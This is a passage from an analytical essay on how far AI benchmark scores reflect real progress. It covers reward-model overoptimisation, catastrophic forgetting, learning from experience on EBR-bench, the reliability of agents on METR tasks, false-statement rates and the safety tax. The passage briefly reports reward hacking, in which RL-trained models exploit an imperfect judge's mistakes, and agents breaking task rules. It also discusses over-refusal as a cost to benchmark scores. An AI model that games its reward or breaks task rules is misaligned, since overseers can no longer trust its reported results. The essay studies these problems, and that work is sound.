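| Text Arena, creative writing | People's votes between two models' writing | Steady rise at the frontier |

LMCA is the most informative of these for philosophical judgement, because it covers three years and compares models with experts. METR's finding that models still score arguments less well than people fits LMCA's trend, which does not reach expert level until 2028. The legal result is weaker evidence, because the two scores appear to come from different versions of the benchmark and a rise from zero can reflect the steep part of an S-curve.

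In the TasteVal benchmark, a model designs experiments to find, for example, the best way to train another model for a specific task. A model with better judgement needs less computing power to reach the same result. The benchmark can measure this only because each experiment produces a numerical result. It is therefore evidence of faster progress in a kind of judgement, but not in work that lacks a clear measure of success.

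None of these series shows a stall, but they use different units, so they cannot show whether AI performance on open-ended work is improving as fast as the ECI. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

The best evidence that AI improves more slowly on real work than on tests is Naam's comparison of test scores with four months of work inside OpenAI. The data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measured how the company's coding agents perform on research tasks assigned by employees. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that success rates generally rose during 2026 across several levels of difficulty. Progress on tests therefore does carry over to real work, though apparently not in full.

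### Is data or feedback missing?

If missing examples explain the gap, models should be weakest where little human work is on record, whereas missing feedback would make them lag even where examples are plentiful. Philosophy fits the feedback explanation, since people have published a great deal of it but nobody can automatically check whether an argument is sound.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the results on programming at OpenAI. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Code is fairly easy to test, and there is plenty of it to train on. The failures may come from a shortage of examples of that specialised work, or the tasks may be harder. Epoch AI found that progress on WeirdML V2 did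 not accelerate even though a computer can score the answers, which also suggests that automatic scoring isn't enough unless developers train for that kind of task.

Developers can replace a missing check with a model that imitates human judgement, but training against an imperfect judge has a known limit. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured it in 2022. A large "gold" model stood in for human opinion, smaller models learnt to imitate its scores, and RL then trained a language model to please the imitators. The gold score followed

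$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where *d* measures how far training had moved the model from its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. The score rises until $\ln d=\alpha/\beta-1$ and then falls, because the model has begun to exploit the judge's mistakes. Larger judges and more examples of the gold model's opinions gave better results. An automatic test for a program can also have loopholes, but a developer can often find and close them.

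People can give more detailed feedback by writing a checklist for grading each answer. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, OpenAI had 262 doctors write 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. Developers can use such checklists as rewards in RL by having a model judge whether an answer meets each item. Todd argues that verifiability is therefore a matter of degree, and that the usual training methods work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer. If so, missing feedback would slow progress and make it more expensive but not stop it, which is consistent with the rising scores on open-ended work.

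## Does forgetting hold back measured progress?

Extra training can damage a model's older skills while adding new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. People also use "forgetting" for two other weaknesses. A model can lose track of details during a long task, and it usually keeps nothing from one task to the next because using it doesn't change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

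### How new training overwrites old skills

A model stores all its skills in the same weights. In an invented model with only two weights, *u* and *v*, suppose task A requires *u* + *v* = 2 and task B requires *u* = 3. Training on A sets both weights to 1. Training on B alone then raises *u* to 3 and leaves *v* at 1, so *u* + *v* becomes 4 instead of 2. The weights *u* = 3 and *v* = −1 would have solved both tasks, but training on B did not penalise errors on A.

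There are three main remedies:

- *Replaying old data.* The developer mixes examples of A into the training on B, which leads to *u* = 3 and *v* = −1. This requires keeping the old data and spending computation on it again.
- *Limiting changes.* A penalty pulls the weights back towards their old values. If it is as strong as the pull towards B's answer, *u* stops at 2, and the model half learns B and half forgets A.
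- *Using RL in place of imitation.* Suppose any answer to B of 2 or more is acceptable. Copying a teacher who answers 3 moves *u* all the way to 3. RL rewards any answer that passes, so *u* can stop near 2.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested the reasoning behind the third remedy. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then on the digits alone. The network only had to say whether a digit was odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. Many different sets of answers could therefore get full marks. How much the network forgot about clothing depended on how far its answers about digits had moved, which they measured by the KL divergence:

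$$\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities that the original and retrained models give to answer *y*. The divergence is zero when the two agree. It predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96 in the small network and 0.71 in language models. RL moved the models less than imitation did, because it reinforces answers a model already gives. But imitation caused even less forgetting than RL when Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the original network's answers.

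### How much do large models forget?

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on one task at a time and measured how many percentage points its accuracy on other tasks fell on average.

| Training task | Imitating its own correct answers | Imitating a larger model | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
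| General knowledge | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 (a gain) |

Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by imitation on the arithmetic puzzles cut its win rate against GPT-4 in a chat test from 41.6% to 0.0%. After RL, it was 42.0%. Gentler training reduced the forgetting, but the models learnt less of the new task. Collecting fresh answers from the model before each pass through the data also made imitation much less damaging.

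RL doesn't always have the advantage. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found in an experiment on science questions that RL preserved more of the original model but learnt the new task more slowly. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model trained by imitation beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test outside its training. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, RL also caused forgetting when the new task was very different from anything the model already did.

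Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that RL can even make a model forget part of what the same run taught it. A model learns nothing from tasks it always passes, so mastered skills can fade. They saved the successful answers from RL runs and trained fresh copies of each model on them, once in the original order and once shuffled. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the success rate on programming was 53.2% with the original order and 57.0% with the shuffled order. The original order did worse in four of six comparisons. Replaying earlier successes reduced forgetting in all six but raised the final success rate in only three.

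Experiments with small models and narrow tasks probably exaggerate how much commercial models forget. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with up to 80 billion parameters after further training on legal or medical material. Training by imitation lowered general scores by an average of 12.7%, while training on pairs of better and worse answers lowered them by about 2.5%. The Llama models lost up to 29.4% on multilingual tests. The averages include changes in behaviour, such as shorter answers, that aren't necessarily lost abilities. Limiting changes to the weights reduced forgetting, but the models also learnt less about law.

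Losses were smaller in released models. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models on each question before and after further training, correcting for lucky guesses. When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was trained to follow instructions, its answers went from right to wrong on 6.7% of the questions and from wrong to right on 8.2%, so its average score would rise slightly and not show the forgetting. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls a change from right to wrong a negative flip, and defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new one gets wrong. For this Qwen model, the rate is about 9%.

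The losses were also uneven. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on the same base, forgot 5.4% overall, but 1.5% in mathematics and 15.7% in culture. The culture category contains only two tests, on sports and film recommendations, so its figure is weak evidence of forgetting about culture in general. Harmon and colleagues also found that some apparent forgetting was a failure to answer in the required format. For example, some coding models put their answers inside program code.

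Forgetting was lowest in mathematics, and the ECI relies heavily on mathematics and programming, so the index probably misses much of the forgetting. The index is also mostly in English, so losses in other languages would barely affect it.

### Do new versions score lower than old ones?

Epoch AI's data includes scores for about 33 updates to the main GPT, Claude Opus, Gemini Pro and Grok models up to July 2026. Four of those updates scored lower than the previous version.

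| Update | ECI before | ECI after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March to June 2023 | 126.2 | 121.9 | −4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to May 2025 | 144.6 | 143.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 150.0 | 149.6 | −0.4 |
| Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.3 Beta, April 2026 | 152.1 | 149.2 | −2.9 |

In every case, the 90% intervals are consistent with no drop. Even a real drop could have a cause other than forgetting, such as safety training or a switch to a smaller, cheaper model. After each of the three drops in 2025 and 2026, the developer passed its earlier score within three months. After the June 2023 drop, OpenAI did not beat the original GPT-4 until it released GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024.

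A model's overall score can rise even when its score on one benchmark falls. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, gave GPT-6 Astra 62 on its coding index, against 55 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra gained 19 points on one component, Terminal-Bench, and 8 on another, but fell from 72% to 68% on the third, DeepSWE. That four-point drop could be real or just variation between runs.

None of these drops lowered the frontier, because a record stands until another model beats it. Forgetting could keep the record flat for long only if it held back every leading developer at once. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of 8 July 2026, o1 held the longest lead since GPT-4, at a little over three months.

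### A graph that could show forgetting

A graph of record scores hides losses twice. It leaves out models that don't set a record, and the score of each record-setting model is a total in which gains can cancel losses. Shen and colleagues' method separates the two. For each task *q*, let *m*(*q*, *t*) be the success rate at time *t* and *m*\*(*q*, *t*) the best rate so far. Averaged over all tasks, the change since the start is

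$$\bar m(t)-\bar m(0)=\underbrace{E\big[m^*(q,t)-m(q,0)\big]}_{\text{attained gain}}-\underbrace{E\big[m^*(q,t)-m(q,t)\big]}_{\text{unrecovered loss}}$$

In the programming experiment, training in the original order gave an attained gain of 41.8 points and an unrecovered loss of 12.4. Shuffling the order lowered the gain to 37.5 but cut the loss to 4.3, so the net improvement was larger.

The same calculation would work for successive versions of a commercial model. In this invented example, the average score rises by ten points with every version:

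| Version | Welsh | Programming | Law | Average | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 45 | 90 | 75 | 70 | 25 | 5 |

The model is still much worse at Welsh than it was at the start. A graph of the last column would show this decline, but a graph of the averages doesn't. Evaluators would need to test each version several times, since a lucky early score would otherwise make it look as if the model had later got worse.

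Forgetting can slow progress without causing the rate of progress to decline over time. If each new version lost a tenth of its gain to forgetting, progress would be a tenth slower throughout, but its rate would stay constant. The rate would fall only if the lost share grew. None of these studies tracks that share across generations of frontier models, so the evidence supports the claim that progress is slower than it would be without forgetting, but doesn't show by how much or that measured progress has slowed.

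### Losing details during a long task

A model can work only with the text in its context, which has a maximum length. On longer tasks, many systems use compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary. The model may then lack details the summary left out. It can also neglect instructions still in the context. OpenAI says earlier models sometimes treated a user's mid-task guidance as a new goal and lost sight of the original request, and that GPT-6 Astra keeps better track.

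This kind of forgetting can greatly lower a model's score. The software developer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the benchmark's default software, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which preserved the model's reasoning between requests and used compaction. The second run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that better memory during a task can raise top scores without any change to the model.

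A longer context doesn't always help. In a board-game test by Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with compaction at 250,000 tokens than with a much longer context, but Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with compaction.

### EBR-bench and learning from experience

EBR-bench tests whether models get better with practice. A model repeatedly plays the opening of *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based game in which a player explores a wilderness and can complete 21 objectives. The model gets the rules and can keep notes between games.

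Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 games. All three stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives. Newer models did better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

Much of the trouble came from fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and so shortens each in-game day. The expert took about 0.6 fatigue a round, random play took 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1. The models also tried few of the 32 basic types of deck. Even a guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes couldn't be the whole problem. (A more detailed guide later helped more.)

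GPT-6 Astra soon got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned the card because it bypassed much of the strategy the test was meant to measure.

Epoch AI now measures learning by comparing a model's score after ten games with its score when it gets only two. In July the difference was zero or negative. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three. Epoch AI changed the instructions and other parts of the test in between, so better models may not account for all the improvement. An outside audit concluded that the set-up could understate what models can learn.

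The ECI frontier rose steadily for almost two years before models showed any learning on EBR-bench. Models' limited ability to learn from experience therefore didn't stop the rise, probably because most benchmarks present each task separately and learning from experience does little to raise scores on them.

### Does weak learning limit usefulness?

A person in a new job may need four hours for the first monthly report and one hour for the tenth, because by then they have learnt where the data are and what the boss dislikes. A model that remembers nothing from earlier reports would make the same mistakes every month. METR's time horizon doesn't capture this difference, because METR compares models with people who are new to each task. A model could match a new hire on every task in the suite and still be less useful than someone with a year's experience. Epoch AI adds that a model able to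 learn on the job could succeed at work it did badly at first, but might also acquire dangerous abilities after its developer had finished testing it.

The usual reply is that models can make up for this by keeping earlier work in a long context, writing notes, or getting new skills when developers retrain them. There is some evidence for each. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which has 301 tasks in six sequences, the top-ranked system was Claude Sonnet 4.6 simply learning from earlier tasks in its context. Opus 5.5's gain on EBR-bench shows that notes can work. Retraining can bring fast progress, even on games. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that frontier models won over 90% of games of *Slay the Spire*, a card game, at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. A few months earlier, they could barely beat it.

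Retraining is the least convincing substitute in an ordinary workplace. It helps with *Slay the Spire* because every copy of the game has the same rules. But an AI developer may never see a particular company's files or know what its managers want. Notes and long contexts can supply that knowledge, but a gain of a few objectives over ten games is weak evidence that they can replace a year's experience. A more direct test would be to give models and new employees the same job for several months and compare how quickly each improved.

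## Is reliability improving more slowly than capability?

A model with a 50% time horizon of twelve hours fails about half the time on twelve-hour tasks. An assistant that fails that often may still be useful to someone who checks its work, but few people would let it issue refunds unsupervised. Reliability, which is how consistently a model succeeds at what it can do, could be low but rising as fast as capability, or it could be rising more slowly.

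### What counts as reliable

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) argues that an average success rate leaves out most of what a user needs to know. Suppose one model has an 80% chance of passing any task on each attempt, while another always passes 80% of tasks and always fails the rest. Both average 80%, but if they attempt each task five times, the first will pass all five attempts on about 33% of tasks and the second on 80%.

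The strictest common measure of reliability is how often a model succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task. For the best models, this rate can be far below the rate of succeeding at least once. METR's set had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably.

Researchers also measure three other things:

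- *Robustness to rewording.* They give the model the same task in different words and divide its new success rate by the original one.
- *Calibrated confidence.* When a model says it is 80% sure, it should be right 80% of the time. A model that reports 70% confidence on everything and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the mistakes. Researchers therefore also check whether it is more confident when it is right, which they call discrimination.
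- *False statements.* They count how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of a right one or an admission that it doesn't know.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a job consists of many steps, any uncorrected error ruins it, and errors strike independently.

| Chance of error per step | Success over 100 steps | Longest job with at least 80% success | Longest job with at least 50% success |
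|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 22 steps | 68 steps |
| 0.5% | 61% | 44 steps | 138 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 223 steps | 692 steps |

Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on each step would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible job ten times as long. Catching mistakes has the same effect. A model that errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors is left with errors on 0.1% of steps, as in the bottom row. People also rely on correcting their mistakes. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts, so without corrections they would often fail to finish a job of 100 steps.

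In this simple model, halving the error rate doubles the length of the longest job an AI can complete at both levels of success. Reliability would then be lower than capability but grow at the same pace.

### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, supposed that a model has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

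$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the 50% horizon, which serves as the model's half-life. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which $S(t)=0.8$:

$$t_{80}=h\,\log_2(1/0.8)\approx 0.32\,h$$

A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours should have an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 13 minutes. The measured 80% horizons are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the figures for o3 and GPT-5, which, like the others, are METR's estimates.

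| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by half-life model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 37 s | 5.7 | 68 s |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 44 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 53 min | 32 min | 5.4 | 56 min |
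| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 3 h 51 min |

The half-life model predicts a ratio of 3.1 for every model, and none comes close. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a note from February 2026, gave up the constant failure rate. Ord credits Gus Hamilton, who had refitted the data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival. It adds one parameter, *k*:

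$$S(t)=2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. When *k* is below 1, failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. The fitted values cluster around 0.6, which makes the 50% horizon about 6.6 times the 80% horizon. That is much closer to the measured ratios, though it is too high for the OpenAI models and too low for the two Claude models.

A failure rate can fall even if no model becomes more reliable as it works. Suppose half the tasks are familiar, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are unfamiliar, with a half-life of one hour. Most early failures happen on the unfamiliar tasks, so familiar tasks make up a growing share of those that haven't yet failed. Across all tasks, the success rate drops to 80% at about 40 minutes and to 50% at about three hours. The 80% horizon is 0.22 of the 50% horizon, although each kind of task follows the half-life model exactly.

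METR's data contain a lot of this variation between tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that when the same model attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if the chance of success depended only on how long a task takes humans and each attempt were independent.

The 80% horizon therefore mostly reflects how many tasks of a given length a model can do, and is a poor measure of whether the model will succeed again on a task it has already passed. A wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons isn't unique to AI. Ord reports a *k* of about 0.37 for people, which would make their 80% horizon about one twenty-first of their 50% horizon. For the same 50% horizon, a lower *k* means more failures on short tasks but more successes on very long ones.

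### Has the gap between the horizons widened?

The ratio is about twice as high for the two Claude models as for the other four. Release date alone doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out five days before Claude Opus 4.5 and has a ratio similar to GPT-5's. Ord had expected Opus 4.5's *k* to be closer to the human value and was puzzled that the estimate was similar to those for other AI models.

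METR's method of fitting the curve may explain much of the difference. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. This shortens the 80% horizon and, for the strongest models, lengthens the 50% horizon. When METR removed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and the ratio between them dropped to about four. Failures on easy tasks are real unreliability, but they shouldn't raise the estimate of how well a model does on twelve-hour tasks.

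Errors in the human times also distort the ratio. After roughly correcting for them, METR estimated 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes for Opus 4.6, a ratio of six.

METR also tried giving all models the same slope, which forces the ratio to be the same for each. For Opus 4.6, this implies horizons of about 8 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 35 minutes, a ratio of about 5.2. This curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than any other METR tried. Nguyen and Fithian likewise found that a shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. The data therefore don't support drawing strong conclusions from one model's ratio. However, a shared slope couldn't reveal a real but gradual increase in the ratio, because it assumes the ratio is the same for every model.

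The doubling times are also close. In their original paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated 213 days for the 80% horizon and 212 for the 50% horizon, and in 2026 METR's time-horizon page still described the two trends as very similar. The first and last rows of the table give about 155 days for the 80% horizon and 138 for the 50% horizon, but this calculation is cruder because it uses only two models. METR also later corrected a fitting mistake that had made most 80% horizons too short, especially for older models. Correcting GPT-4's figure would make the growth in 80% horizons somewhat slower. Still, 155 days is within METR's 95% interval for the 50% doubling time since 2023.

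Reliability clearly lags capability on METR's tasks, since the 80% time horizon is roughly five to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. There is only weak evidence that reliability also improved more slowly up to early 2026. Even by the cruder estimate, the 80% horizon doubled every five months, faster than the seven months METR first reported for the 50% horizon.

### Reliability against accuracy

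The strongest evidence that reliability is improving more slowly comes from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years and ending with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models did 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. (They dropped the other 24 τ-bench tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them.)

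Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of the data and asked each model how confident it was in its result. They calculated twelve measures from the results and averaged most of them into one reliability score between 0 and 1.

Overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose substantially. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The separate measures moved quite differently:

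| Measure | Change in recent models |
|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated attempts | Little improvement |
| Robustness to rewording | Modest improvement |
| Robustness to tool failures and format changes | Most models already near the maximum |
| Calibration | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination | Better on τ-bench, no clear gain on GAIA |
| Breaking the rules of a task | Much less frequent |

The overall score leaves out the last of these because the researchers didn't want a good average to hide rare but serious violations. It includes robustness to faults, on which most models have little room to improve. The score is therefore flat partly because of saturation, which also flattens other benchmarks.

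The measure of repeated outcomes has a different problem. For a task that the model passes in a fraction $\hat p$ of its attempts, the consistency score is

$$(2\hat p-1)^2$$

A task that the model always fails gets a consistency score of 1, the same as one it always passes. If a better model starts passing that task half the time, its score falls towards 0, even though it is more useful for the task. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a problem. Small models may also score well because they fail the hard tasks every time. Measuring the share of tasks passed on all five attempts would avoid this problem, because a model would get no credit for failing consistently.

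The published version of the study, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, corrects a mistake in how an earlier draft calculated this consistency score, but the main conclusion stayed the same. The study is good evidence that some kinds of reliability rise more slowly than accuracy on these two benchmarks, and it fits many users' experience of agents that do something impressive one day and fail at it the next. But 26 tasks is a small sample, and the researchers used only one software set-up for each benchmark. Reliability and accuracy scores also measure different things, so the flatter line for reliability doesn't show how far it lags.

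### Are models making fewer false statements?

Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. This concern included invented facts, other inaccuracies and the work of checking for them.

The rate of false statements has not fallen steadily. On PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about public figures, o1 gave false answers 16% of the time, and its more capable successor o3 33% of the time. o3 also gave more correct answers than o1, because it made more claims overall. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5, when reasoning before answering, had a 65% lower rate of false claims than o3 on prompts typical of ChatGPT use.

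Models can make far fewer false statements without knowing more. OpenAI compared two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Measured by correct answers alone, the newer model is slightly worse than the older one, although it makes about a third as many false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues partly blame this way of scoring for the problem. If a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", a model with a 25% chance of being right gains by guessing. If a wrong answer loses one point and a right one earns one, the same guess loses half a point on average.

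Artificial Analysis found a similar change in Google's models, using a test that penalises wrong answers. Among the questions Gemini 3 Pro didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, released three months later, the figure was 50%. This result and the better calibration that Rabanser and colleagues found suggest that developers can improve this aspect of reliability quickly when they train for it. The tests use different questions and ways of counting, so we can't combine them into a single trend, but the recent results don't show that progress in reducing false statements is lagging behind capability.

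### Do 50% tasks become 80% tasks?

People who expect rapid progress often reply that low reliability is temporary, because the tasks a model passes half the time today are the tasks its successors will pass four times in five. If the ratio between the two horizons stays constant, the delay is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings in the ratio:

$$\text{delay}=d\,\log_2(h/t_{80})$$

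With a doubling time *d* of 3.6 months, a ratio of 5.2 gives a delay of nearly nine months, and a ratio of 10.3 gives a year.

Results from past models fit this fairly well. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes on METR's revised tasks. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. Much the same happened earlier with far shorter tasks. GPT-3.5 had a 50% horizon of 36 seconds in March 2022, and GPT-4 had an 80% horizon of 37 seconds a year later, although METR used different task sets for the two.

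The argument is therefore right about 80% success, but 80% is a low standard for work that nobody checks. The delay for 99% is much harder to estimate. Under the half-life model, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, a delay of 22 months, so an AI model with a 50% horizon of twelve hours would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. Under the Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6, the fraction is about 1/1,160, a delay of three years, and the same AI model would have a 99% horizon of about 37 seconds. The logistic curve fits METR's data about as well as the Weibull, yet Ord says it makes the 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull does.

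METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. That is a reasonable guess, but the similarity between those two trends is weak evidence about a part of the curve where the models differ so much.

Retrying can shorten the wait when someone can check the result, but by less than the average success rate suggests. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 88% of the time. A model would have the same average if it always passed a third of the tasks, always failed another third and had a 50% chance on the rest, which is roughly the pattern METR found for GPT-5 on tasks of about two hours. Three attempts would then succeed on only 63% of tasks, because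 the tasks it always fails require a better model.

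## Does safety training lower benchmark scores?

Safety measures can lower a model's benchmark scores in three ways. Safety training can damage other skills, because new training sometimes overwrites old abilities. A model can also learn to refuse too readily, and most benchmarks count a refusal as a wrong answer. Finally, safeguards outside the model can lower its scores. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block or redirect whatever looks dangerous, and monitors that can stop the model partway through a task.

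Researchers call the lost capability an alignment tax or, in work on reasoning models, a safety tax. The cause matters because a developer can recover skills blocked by a filter by removing the filter, but needs more training to recover skills that safety training has damaged.

### The tax in early chatbots

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic with the first study of the alignment tax, in 2021. Before each task, they gave the model a long prompt made of sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt did not reduce the performance of their larger models.

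A clear loss appeared the next year in InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Long Ouyang and colleagues had people rank the model's answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used RL to make the first model produce answers that the second rated highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People liked the results, but scores fell on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues then changed what the training maximised to

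$$E[r]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\gamma\,E[\ln\pi(x)]$$

Here *r* is the predicted rating, and the second term penalises the model $\pi$ for moving away from its earlier version, $\pi_0$. The added last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text *x*. This removed much of the drop in benchmark scores, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Strengthening the second term instead worked less well.

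Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that RLHF badly lowered the test scores of their small models, but their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. In 2023, OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, and the average score went from 73.7% to 74.0%. Some of that RLHF was meant to make the model more helpful, so the averages could hide a small loss from the safety part.

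*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues, which still found that RLHF made a model worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which averages the weights from before and after RLHF, but the survey notes that a slight loss remained.

### Larger losses in reasoning models

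In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models further on safety data alone. One of their datasets, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful questions with refusals preceded by almost no reasoning. Training on it made the models much safer but cut average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks by 15.2 points for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and by 14.6 for another model, LIMO. Training on a second dataset, SafeChain, which contains longer reasoning written by a larger DeepSeek model, also lowered accuracy significantly.

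Huang and colleagues suspected that safety data would do less damage if it resembled what the model already writes. *RL's Razor* is consistent with this, since it found that models forget more when training changes their answers more. On that theory, SafeChain should do the least damage to the DeepSeek model. But it also improved that model's safety less than the others', so the model may just have learned less from it.

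These are probably close to worst cases, because the safety training came last, with nothing mixed in to maintain the older skills, and DirectRefusal in effect teaches a reasoning model to stop reasoning. Bai's larger models and GPT-4 showed no such loss, at least on the tests their developers used, so the survey overstates the problem when it defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause.

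Researchers have since proposed several ways to reduce the loss. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, one group wrote new safety examples that prompt the model to use what it already knows about harm, and another froze the parameters most important for reasoning while training the rest. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses RL. It first fine-tunes the model briefly to think about safety, then picks training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards answers that pass automatic checks. It measures the tax as

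$$\Delta_r=\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)-\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)$$

where $\mathcal{J}_r$ is reasoning performance and $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the parameters before and after safety training. A negative value is a tax, and zero or above means that safety cost nothing.

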